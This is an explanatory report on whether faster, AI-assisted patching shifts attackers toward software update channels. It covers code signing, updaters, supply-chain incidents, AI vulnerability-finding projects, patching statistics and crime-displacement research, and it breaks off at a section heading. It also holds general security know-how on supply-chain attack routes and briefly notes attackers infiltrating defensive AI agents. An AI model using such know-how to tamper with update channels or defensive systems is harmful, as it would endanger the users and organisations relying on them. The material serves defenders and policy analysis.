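# Does Faster Patching Push Attackers Towards Software Update Channels?

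## How does a software update reach a computer, and who has to be trusted on the way?

A software update changes a program already on a computer or replaces it with a new version. Some updates add features, and many repair security flaws. Phones, browsers, cars and the servers behind websites receive updates mostly over the internet, often unattended. The update channel is everything that carries a new version from its maker to a user's machine. It consists of the systems that build the program, the key that signs it, the server or public store that holds it for download, and the updater, a program on the machine that fetches and installs it.

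Updates are the main defence against attackers who search software for flaws. They also put new code on a very large number of machines at once, whose owners have agreed in advance to run it. A supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier they trust, takes advantage of that agreement.

### Flaws, fixes and the time between them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, such as a login check that lets the wrong person through. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability. The usual fix is a patch, a change to the installed software that corrects the flaw. An owner can also put a firewall in front of a vulnerable program or switch off the faulty feature, but only a patch or a newer version removes the flaw and keeps the feature, as Souppaya and Scarfone explain in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), written for the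 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists, so even diligent owners have nothing to install. An n-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known or already fixed, but still present on machines that nobody has updated. The patch window is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given machine. It may close overnight for a home browser, while the owner of a medical device may have to wait until the manufacturer has tested and certified the change.

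Releasing a patch can increase the danger to computers that have not yet installed it, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. The NSA (2018), the US signals-intelligence agency, warned in its list of ten priorities for defenders that attackers study new patches and often have exploits ready soon afterwards, and that these n-day exploits, which target publicly known flaws, can do as much damage as zero-days.

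### Writing and building the new version

Suppose a company's programmers have found a flaw in their product and want to repair it on a million machines. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for protecting software against tampering. Its *Supply chain threats* divides the update's path to those machines into stages and gives an example of the danger at each. Most of the examples are real attacks.

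An update starts as source code, the text that programmers write. The code is kept in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Users have to trust the people who can write to the repository, the colleagues who review their changes and the server that holds the result. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the code added a change that sent money to the contractor. SLSA's remedy is to have a second person review changes. Review would not have helped the makers of the PHP programming language in the same way, because attackers broke into the project's code server and inserted two malicious changes. Later safeguards don't help when the maker is the attacker, as with SpySheriff, a product on SLSA's list that claimed to remove spyware but was itself malicious.

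Next, a build system turns the source code into a program that a computer can run and adds its dependencies, which are components written by others that the program needs. The finished program is very hard to read, and the people who reviewed the source code do not normally read it, so they can miss a change made during the build. Intruders made such changes at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded the resulting updates, which had valid signatures, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026). One proposed answer is provenance, a verifiable record of which source code and build process produced a release.

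### What a signature proves

Before releasing a program, its maker attaches a cryptographic signature, which lets a computer check who issued the program and that nobody has altered it since. This is called code signing. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes the usual roles of a developer who submits code, a signer who manages the keys, and a verifier, which is normally software on the receiving machine.

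The signer generates a private key, which makes signatures and must stay secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which checks them and can go to anyone. If a single character of the program changes after signing, the check fails. Nobody can tell from a public key alone whose it is, so the signer usually sends it to a certification authority, a company that confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate linking the signer's name to the key. The receiving machine holds a small set of trust anchors, generally certificates that came with the operating system or the product. It accepts a signature only if it can trace the signer's certificate back to one of them.

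A valid signature is therefore evidence that the program has not changed since someone signed it, and that the signer controlled the named company's private key. It does not show that the program is harmless. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certification authorities and browser makers, made this explicit in its *Guidelines For The Issuance And Management Of Extended Validation Code Signing Certificates* (2024), which covered the certificates with the strictest identity checks. Those certificates did not warrant that code was free from "vulnerabilities, malware, bugs, or other problems", that the named company was honest, or that its code was safe to install. The Forum replaced the guidelines in 2020, but under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), a certificate still identifies the publisher and no particular program, so it does not show that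 anyone has inspected the code.

Even the conclusion about identity depends on how well the signer guards the key. Cooper and colleagues list five threats:

- theft of the private key
- certificates issued without authorisation
- misplaced trust in a certificate or key
- the signing of unauthorised or malicious code
- weak cryptography

In the first four cases, the cryptography works as designed, and the computer accepts the program because its signature is valid. Protection therefore depends mostly on procedure. The signer should check who is requesting a signature and whether they are authorized, and can require two or more people to approve each request. Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum has also required publishers to keep their private keys in special hardware, and since March 2026 it has limited new certificates to 460 days. The hardware makes a key much harder to copy, but it doesn't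 prevent the signing of malicious code that arrives through the company's normal process, as the altered SolarWinds builds did.

### From the server to the machine

The maker now uploads the signed program to a release server. Users have to trust whoever holds the password or token that permits uploads. At Codecov, which makes testing software for developers, attackers used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in the online storage from which customers downloaded directly. Copies of a server, known as mirrors, raise the same problem, because whoever runs one can change what is on it. SLSA cites a researcher who ran mirrors of several popular software stores and could have used them to serve malicious packages.

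A signature is most useful when an intruder has broken into the server that distributes updates. If the receiving machine checks the signature against a key that the server does not hold, the intruder cannot simply swap in another program. If the machine checks nothing, every user's security depends on that one server. Some makers go further and divide the authority over releases among several keys. The Update Framework, a published design, uses this approach and is the basis for tools such as Pigweed's *pw_software_update*, a toolkit for building secure updaters.

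Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, publishes the design of the updater from which Google builds its own. The updater runs silently and wakes once an hour. If at least five hours have passed since the last check, it may contact a server and report which programs the machine has, along with details of the operating system and hardware. The server then decides whether an update is due. Chromium's engineers gave the server that decision to keep the updater simple, and they write that updaters "trust the server's response". If an update is due, the updater downloads an installer, which is itself a program, and runs it.

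Updaters can check a file before they run it. Mozilla's *Software Update:Service Components* describes an application updater in which one part looks for new versions, another downloads them, and a third checks the integrity of the download. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to confirm that a patch is authentic and unaltered before testing it and again before installing it, because it may have come from a rogue source or been changed on the way. These checks establish where a file came from and whether it is intact, but they do not examine what it will do.

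Updates are often installed with high privileges, meaning the right to change any file on the machine. Chromium's updater needs them when the browser is installed once for all of a computer's users, which is efficient but puts the browser under the control of the system's most powerful account. Souppaya and Scarfone note the same need for patches to firmware, the software inside a machine's hardware. An attacker who breaks in through an ordinary program often has to find another flaw to gain high privileges, whereas a malicious update can have them from the start.

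After installing a new version, the updater reports whether the installation worked, and Google can use those reports to stop serving a bad installer. When Google releases a new version of the updater itself, it also releases a control version, functionally identical to the old one, and compares the two. This protects well against updates that break things, but the reports would reveal little about a malicious update that installs cleanly and leaves the program working. That is presumably why Souppaya and Scarfone suggest watching for changes in how patched software behaves, in case the patch "was itself compromised".

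### Three kinds of delivery

A vendor's own updater, like those of Chrome and Firefox, serves one company's products. That company typically writes the code, runs the build, holds the signing key and operates the server, so the user trusts a single organisation with the whole process. The updater usually updates itself the same way. Chromium's updater switches to a new version of itself only after that version passes a self-test, which includes downloading and applying a trial update.

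An operating system's updater replaces the software that all other programs depend on. In Google's Fuchsia operating system, for example, a checker regularly fetches a package that contains the files and rules for updating the system, according to Fuchsia's *The update package*. The checker compares a fingerprint of the package's system image, calculated from its contents, with the fingerprint of the running system. If the package has changed, an update starts, and the device restarts when the update is done. An unexpected difference between the fingerprints can also reveal that something other than the official updater has changed the system.

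Some operating systems also deliver a lot of software that their makers did not write. Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, distribute tens of thousands of packages from outside projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. Enyedi reports that nearly 30,000 of those packages depend, directly or through other packages, on the libraries of xz, a compression tool. Ubuntu users therefore rely on xz's maintainers even if they have never heard of xz. One contributor slowly won the xz project's trust and used it to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into machines that run the software.

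Developers use package managers to fetch dependencies from a package registry. A registry is a public store, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, where practically anyone can open an account and publish. The developer names the components to install, and the package manager fetches those, the components they depend on, and so on. SLSA calls dependencies "highly recursive" because each one has its own authors, build system, credentials and server, and therefore its own full set of threats. Developers can also pick the wrong package. An attacker once uploaded a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool.

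These routes connect when a company builds a component from a package manager into its product, then signs the product and delivers it through its own updater. A user who has installed only official updates may therefore be running code from a stranger's registry account, and the company's valid signature does not show this.

### Why machines now update themselves

For a long time, organisations habitually delayed patches because a patch can break a working system, testing it first takes time and staff, and restarting a machine interrupts its work. Souppaya and Scarfone explain that installing patches quickly gives attackers less time but raises the risk of disruption, while careful testing does the reverse. They favour speed because an owner can schedule and control most of the disruption from patching, but not a break-in. They also think large organisations have too many machines, programs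 and patches to keep up by hand.

The NSA reached the same conclusion when it ranked ten priorities by their effectiveness against the most capable attackers. Its first priority was to apply all updates, automate the process as far as possible and take the updates directly from the vendor. If exploits follow patches quickly, a person who reads a notice and schedules the installation for next month is too slow.

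The European Union has turned the advice into law. From 11 December 2027 its Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products, where applicable, to turn on automatic security updates by default and give users an easy way to opt out or postpone them. Products for professional networks and industrial plants are exempt where users would not expect automatic updates, because a sudden change could interfere with operations. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents. One example in the law is an attacker putting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates.

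An exploit for an n-day works on machines that haven't installed the fix, but a malicious update also works on machines that are up to date, and it reaches them sooner the faster they update. Automatic updating shortens the patch window, the time between a fix's release and its installation, but it makes users rely more heavily on everyone between the source code and the installer. AI systems now find and repair vulnerabilities much faster than people did, which could shorten the window further. If faster fixes make old flaws less useful to attackers, does the update channel become the better target?

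## Has AI shortened the time it takes to patch?

A flaw remains useful to attackers against a particular machine until someone has found it, written a fix, released the fix and installed it there. AI could speed up any of these four stages without making the others much faster. Attackers will lose interest in known flaws only if installation gets faster, but most of the published evidence is about finding flaws and writing fixes.

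### Finding flaws and writing fixes

The most controlled test comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025), teams built programs that used large language models to find and repair vulnerabilities in source code without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, so they knew what there was to find, and scoring favoured quick and accurate patches. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems analysed 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, entrants found 37% and patched 25%. The average time to submit a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes between the two rounds, and each task in the final cost about $152.

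The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, which were harder to repair. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for these flaws, all in Java programs, and none for the six flaws in C, the language of most operating systems. The 45 minutes also cover only the time until a system submitted its patch for scoring. In a live project, somebody still has to decide whether the report describes a real vulnerability, check that the patch breaks nothing and publish a new version.

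DARPA then paid the finalists to try their systems on live software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, the company that came third, told the publication that AI could do in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months. Google had a similar project, CodeMender, which used AI to write repairs that each program's maintainers had to approve. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that open-source projects accepted 72 of CodeMender's security fixes in six months.

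The numbers grew much larger in 2026. In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started Project Glasswing and gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. After a month the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

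Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and has published running totals for each step from discovery to repair. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the totals for reports and patches on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
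|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The maintainers, many of them volunteers, fixed more than 500 flaws in those five months, but the number of reports without a known fix tripled. In May, Anthropic could reasonably point out that most of its reports were new. By November, all 1,596 reports in the May total were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, 967 would still have had none. Some will never need one, because Anthropic sent 1,129 reports without checking them first, as maintainers sometimes ask it to. A few maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But these exceptions would have to be very common to account for most of the gap.

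Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. Six outside security firms reproduce the flaws that the models report and judge how serious they are. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers are the next source of delay. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported.

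Outside checks have also lowered the count of serious flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Garrity still thinks AI tools are very good at finding vulnerabilities, and the disagreement is mostly about how many of those vulnerabilities matter.

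Repair is much faster when the organisation that receives the report owns the code. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, which Anthropic attributes in large part to the companies owning the code. Chrome is the best documented case. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how one AI agent proposes several fixes for a flaw, another criticises them, and others write tests before a human developer reviews the result. One flaw that the agents found had been in the code for over 13 years. Chrome versions 149 and 150 contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined. By the end of July the year's total had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

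Most of these figures are counts of flaws, and a team can fix many more flaws without fixing any one of them sooner. Google does report that it takes one to two days to assess a Chrome flaw, fix it, test the fix and release it. No comparable figure exists for open-source software as a whole, but the backlog suggests that many flaws now remain unfixed for months after maintainers receive a report.

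### Releasing the fix

Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can start studying a fix before its release. A fix would ordinarily take weeks to get from that code into the version most people run, so Google's engineers copy fixes for serious flaws straight into the current version. In July 2026, Google was moving to a new major version every two weeks, with weekly security updates, and was testing two security updates a week.

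Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month, on Patch Tuesday. Its releases grew in 2026. The June release was the largest to that date, according to Computer Weekly's *Established enterprise patching models dead in the water, says report* (2026). Poireault (2026) reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that by October Microsoft had broken its own record in three consecutive months. Poireault's magazine put the October release at more than 1,400 vulnerabilities. Other suppliers' releases grew too. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, had over five times as many patches as usual.

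Unlike more frequent releases, bigger monthly releases don't get fixes to customers sooner. A fix that is ready the day after Patch Tuesday still usually waits for the next one, and the customer then has more changes to test at once. AI has clearly increased the number of fixes that vendors release, but only some vendors have published a faster schedule, with Chrome the clearest example.

### Installing it

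Verizon, the US telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of security breaches using data from police forces, security firms and others. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the latest edition. The median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon also looked at vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, taken from a public list kept by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed 26% of these, compared with 38% a year earlier.

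Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. Tenable, whose researchers contributed data to the study, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that organisations had nearly 50% more flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025. Suppose an organisation's list grew from 100 flaws to 150. It would have fixed 38 in the first year and 39 in the second. On these figures, organisations were patching about as many flaws as before but could not keep up with the increase. If that is right, a large increase in AI-written fixes would lengthen the queue of patches waiting to be installed unless installation also became easier.

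Verizon's incidents run from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview and the other strong models of 2026. They therefore show how slow installation already was, and nothing about the effect of those models. The later measurements are not much help on this point:

- Moody's, the credit-rating company, published figures in October 2026 that Poireault reports. The median time to patch was 87 days for flaws known to be exploited and 107 days for the rest. But the data came from February 2026 and covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years, and Moody's warned that patching times might have changed since. The sample also differs from Verizon's, so the higher figure does not show that patching slowed further.
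- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed companies that run computer systems for others. Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports that 45% of them took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. One slow provider of this kind leaves all its customers exposed.
- Detectify, a security company, looked at the open flaws of 1,293 firms. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, gives the share of serious ones older than 90 days as 86% to 97%. This sounds worse than it is, because quickly fixed flaws drop out of such a count and neglected ones stay in it for years. It measures the backlog, and a firm that patched most new flaws within a day could still have an old one.

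None of these isolates the months since April 2026. We can say only that there is no published sign that companies in general are installing fixes faster, and that they were getting slower in the last good measurements.

Governments have responded with deadlines. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order to US federal civilian agencies. CISA (2026) gave as one reason that AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and its exploitation. The order ranks each flaw by four questions, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out:

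- Can people reach the affected machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets three of the four criteria, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some vulnerabilities within 3 days* (2026). In some cases it must also check whether anyone broke in before it applied the patch. Less dangerous flaws have deadlines of up to 60 days, and the least dangerous can wait for the next major upgrade. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* (2026) cites an analysis at one large agency in which only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day rule and 60% could wait. Agencies cannot patch everything quickly,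 so the directive concentrates their effort on very few flaws.

Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules. It is too early to measure whether agencies meet the new deadlines. The directive does not bind private companies, although CISA encourages them to follow it.

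### When the attack comes before the fix

Time-to-exploit is the time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated the mean for 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came a week before the fix on average.

A mean can mislead here, because a few very early attacks pull it down. If one flaw is attacked 30 days before its fix comes out and two others are attacked four and five days after theirs, the mean is minus seven days, yet an owner who installs every fix within two days is safe from two of the three attacks. The estimate also leaves out the many flaws that attackers never use. It supports Kutscher's conclusion that attacks before a fix are routine, but it doesn't show what share of attacks a quick update would have stopped.

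Installing patches faster cannot help against a zero-day. The software's maker can help by finding the flaw before attackers do, which is the purpose of projects like Glasswing, or by producing the fix sooner once attacks have begun. Until a fix exists, the owner can only limit the damage. This is part of the reason Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec, interviewed in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), wants organisations to look beyond patching and assume that an exploit exists.

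Faster installation helps against attacks that follow disclosure, but it has to be very fast. The figure in the title of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, comes from the security company Rapid7, whose data cover the third quarter of 2026. An organisation that cut its patching time from 43 days to 30 would still have patched too late for nearly all of those attacks, while one that cut it to two days might have stopped many of them. The time between disclosure and exploitation is probably still shrinking. According to Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI will almost certainly reduce it.

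### Who gets fixes sooner

Browser users have gained the most, because one company handles every stage up to the download. In Chrome, the main remaining delay is that people put off restarting the browser, and they can do so for longer than the one or two days Google needs to produce the fix. Google has begun restarting Chrome on Macs when an update is waiting and no window is open, and is working on a way to replace most of Chrome's parts while the browser is running.

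Cloud services are in a similar position, because the company that writes the fix often also runs the machines that need it, and its customers have nothing to install. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems with Mythos Preview. Published measurements of how quickly cloud companies install their fixes are lacking, so this is a fairly safe inference from how the services work.

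Companies that run their own servers now get more fixes but have much the same staff to test and schedule them. The Verizon figures mostly describe such organisations. ENISA expects slow internal approval to push some providers of critical services towards patching without human sign-off, and warns that checking AI-written patches may become another bottleneck.

Embedded devices, the computers inside medical equipment and industrial machinery, have benefited least from AI. Their owners often run customised hardware on which patches are hard to test and sometimes impossible to install. Jen Roberts, an official at the health research agency that co-funded DARPA's contest, put the average time to patch software in healthcare at 491 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. After the contest, Theori signed agreements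 with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure to look for flaws. Trail of Bits, which came second, did better with medical devices. It worked with the US health department and says it has fixed many vulnerabilities in them.

AI therefore closes known flaws sooner in browsers, and probably in cloud services. Attackers targeting a company's servers or a hospital's equipment still have plenty of old flaws to choose from. If faster patching does push attackers elsewhere, the effect should appear first among those who used to rely on flaws in browsers and other software that updates itself.

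## Why might faster patching move attackers to the update channel?

Faster patching could make update channels more dangerous through two effects, substitution and amplification. In substitution, attackers earn less from exploits for known flaws, so they look for another way in, possibly through a supplier's update channel. In amplification, the same attack reaches more machines before anyone stops it, because machines that install every update quickly also install a malicious one quickly. This can happen even if attackers don't change their behaviour. Amplification follows mostly from arithmetic, but only data on attackers can show whether substitution happens.

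### How an exploit loses its value

Criminals who attack machines in large numbers use only a few of the flaws available to them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this by the cost of developing an exploit. An attacker pays most of that cost at the start, and keeping the exploit working afterwards costs very little. The earnings then shrink as owners patch. If there are N machines, a fraction θ of them has the flaw, and owners patch at a rate λ, the number still open to attack after time t is

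N × θ × e^(−λt)

The attacker does best to keep using the old exploit until too few vulnerable machines remain, and then pay for a new one. A second exploit for the same version of the same program wastes money because it gives access to no additional machines. A vendor can therefore fix hundreds of flaws without affecting such an attacker, as long as the flaw in use stays unpatched.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded on its customers' machines up to 2013. For about 800 days after an attack on one flaw, a machine was more likely to face the same attack again than an attack on a new flaw. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) gives a similar figure, almost two years, and adds that the exploit kits on sale to criminals at the time held only three or four exploits each.

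Faster patching means a higher λ. The old exploit stops being profitable sooner, and the attacker can earn less from the next one because its earnings decay at the same higher rate. A malicious update doesn't depend on a missing patch, so its value doesn't decay in this way. Faster patching could therefore give attackers an economic reason to switch to the update channel.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the update channel also attracts attackers because official updates come with a valid signature and privileges. But the same work describes how attackers reached many victims without tampering with updates. In 2023 they used a zero-day in MOVEit Transfer, a widely used file-transfer product, to compromise more than 2,500 organisations and the data of some 90 million people. An attacker who gives up on known flaws could therefore look for zero-days instead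 of attacking suppliers.

Known flaws may also remain valuable to attackers. In the model of Allodi and colleagues, an attacker can replace exploits often if new ones are cheap. AI is making them cheaper. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that, according to Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream, an attacker needed just nine hours after a critical flaw's disclosure to build a working exploit. An exploit made that quickly can be worthwhile even if it works for only a few days. The 800-day figure is therefore weak evidence of how often attackers change exploits now, though the reasoning about costs and earnings still holds.

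The models differ on how much attackers would lose if flaws were fixed faster, because they start from different bottlenecks. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company as a network of connected systems with limited capacity for repairs. If AI finds flaws faster than staff can fix them, the queue grows, and attackers keep their supply of known flaws. This fits the Verizon figures, in which companies were patching more slowly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) assumes that the number of attackers interested in a flaw can grow for as long as it stays open. If it does, halving the time a flaw stays open would remove more than half of the attacks on it, and substitution could be stronger than the simple decay formula suggests. Neither model includes the possibility of attackers moving to a supplier's update channel.

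### What faster updating does to a malicious release

Suppose that 100,000 machines run the same program, and that half of those without the latest version install it in every period of M days. After t days, the share of machines that have installed it is

1 − 2^(−t/M)

and the average machine waits about 1.44 × M days. Now suppose an attacker gets a malicious release into the update channel, and the maker notices and withdraws it after three hours, or an eighth of a day. The table compares a median uptake of 43 days, Verizon's figure, with a median of one day. The last two rows show what happens if the maker takes longer to notice.

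| | Median of 43 days | Median of one day |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a machine lacks a genuine fix | 62 days | 1.4 days |
| Machines reached by a malicious release withdrawn after 3 hours | about 200 | about 8,300 |
| Withdrawn after 1 day | about 1,600 | 50,000 |
| Withdrawn after 180 days | about 94,500 | nearly all 100,000 |

Moving from 43 days to one day cuts the average time without a fix about 43-fold and multiplies the number of machines that the three-hour release reaches by about 41. Slow updating helps only against malicious releases that someone catches early. If the attacker stays hidden for six months, the slow machines are almost as badly off as the fast ones, and they have also gone two months without each genuine fix.

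These two changes don't cancel out, because a machine without a fix is only open to attack, while a machine with the malicious release is already running the attacker's code. But makers release genuine fixes all the time, and malicious releases are rare. Which change matters more depends on how often attackers get into the channel and how often they use known flaws.

The example rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

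- Every machine without the update is equally likely to install it in the next hour. Allodi and colleagues use the same curve, but real machines vary. They cite a measurement in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months, whereas in the 43-day example it takes less than five. Automatic updaters can also be much quicker than the one-day example. Chromium's updater may contact its server about every five or six hours, so a release on offer to everyone for three hours could reach around half of the machines that were switched on.
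- Verizon's 43 days is the time organisations took to fix a flaw completely. It is not the time a typical machine takes to accept a routine update, which may be much shorter. If so, the real change from slow to fast updating is smaller than the table suggests.
- The maker offers the release to everyone at once. Many makers start with a small share of users, which would greatly reduce the number reached, unless the attacker also controls that setting.
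- The maker takes three hours to notice in both cases. If thousands of machines install the release in the first hour, somebody may spot the trouble sooner, and that would reduce amplification.
- Withdrawing the release stops it completely. If copies survive on mirrors, more machines will install it.

None of these assumptions is about attackers' motives, so amplification would occur even if attackers didn't know about faster patching and kept attacking suppliers as often as before.

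### People and passwords

Attackers who give up on known flaws have many options besides the update channel. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, April 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier describes an optimistic case in which AI finds and repairs flaws as part of ordinary software development. Attackers then turn to the parts of a system that are not software. They deceive its users, steal passwords and other credentials, or exploit loopholes, which the system allows but its designers never intended. Schneier calls this "pushing attacks up the stack", meaning away from the code and towards the people who use it.

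Schneier also expects some attackers to stay with software. If defenders can find flaws in old programs but can't repair them, attackers will concentrate on those programs. Zero-days that AI has missed will become more valuable, and attackers may use them sparingly to avoid detection or widely before a patch arrives.

The essay does not single out update channels, but it comes closest when it describes a "self-healing network", where AI agents look for flaws and patch them as soon as they find them. Such a network has to accept new code automatically, so it would be an update channel too. Schneier warns that attackers will try to infiltrate defensive AIs and the networks they communicate over.

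Credential theft is harder to classify, because it is both an alternative to attacking suppliers and a common way to attack them, as at Codecov. If criminals steal more passwords of every kind, they will get more that belong to software developers, even without targeting them. A rise in supplier attacks could then follow from Schneier's argument even if attackers had no special preference for the update channel.

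### What happened when defences closed off other crimes

Criminologists have long tested whether offenders move when a defence stops them. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made a particular crime harder to commit. It found such displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, it found diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell among targets that the project did not cover. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime that moved to a new place, and on average more was prevented than moved.

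On the face of it, this counts against substitution, since offenders usually didn't move and the benefits spread about as often. But nearly half of the observations were about offenders moving to another place, which is the least relevant kind of movement here. An attacker who swaps an exploit for a malicious update changes method, and perhaps also target. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for US police, breaks the results down by type:

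| What changed | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |

Displacement was more common than diffusion for changes of target and method. The numbers are too small to conclude that displacement is likely here, with only 11 cases of displacement by method. But the difference makes the nearly equal overall rates, 26% and 27%, a poor guide to this question.

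According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, so neither percentage measures how much crime moved. The true extent of displacement may also be larger, because offenders sometimes switch to crimes that are harder to detect. Similarly, an attacker who stopped exploiting known flaws and quietly broke into a supplier could be missing from the statistics for months.

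### Does skill with exploits carry over to suppliers?

Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know, and the less an alternative resembles their old crime, the less likely they are to take it up. Criminologists call this familiarity decay. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists motivation and opportunity as the other main influences. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. Career criminals are more willing to learn a new method, but this takes time, and crime falls in the meantime. When cash machines in New York and Los Angeles became more secure in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and there was no evidence that the robbers had turned to banks.

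Some of the skill in exploiting flaws would carry over to attacks on suppliers, because software companies also run servers that an attacker can break into if they are unpatched. But the attacker then has to learn how the company builds, signs and releases its software, and change something without anyone noticing, which is different work. The contributor who put a backdoor into xz spent a long time earning the project's trust, which is very different from running one exploit against thousands of strangers.

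Allodi and colleagues distinguish mass attackers from small, specialised groups that choose a few valuable targets and have the resources to study them. Intrusions like the one at SolarWinds require a specialised group. These groups can find and use zero-days, so faster patching hurts them relatively little. Faster patching should hurt mass attackers most, but they are the least prepared for such an intrusion. Phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) or publishing on an open package registry would be a smaller change for them.

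Suppliers could become more familiar targets in two ways. Mass attackers mostly take their tools from a shared pool, often by buying them, so one capable group could equip many others. AI can also make up for skill that an attacker lacks. Schneier notes that automated exploitation gives unsophisticated attackers abilities far beyond their understanding. The older studies of displacement describe offenders who had to learn a new method themselves, so these studies may underestimate how far attackers with AI will move.

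### Three cases with measurements

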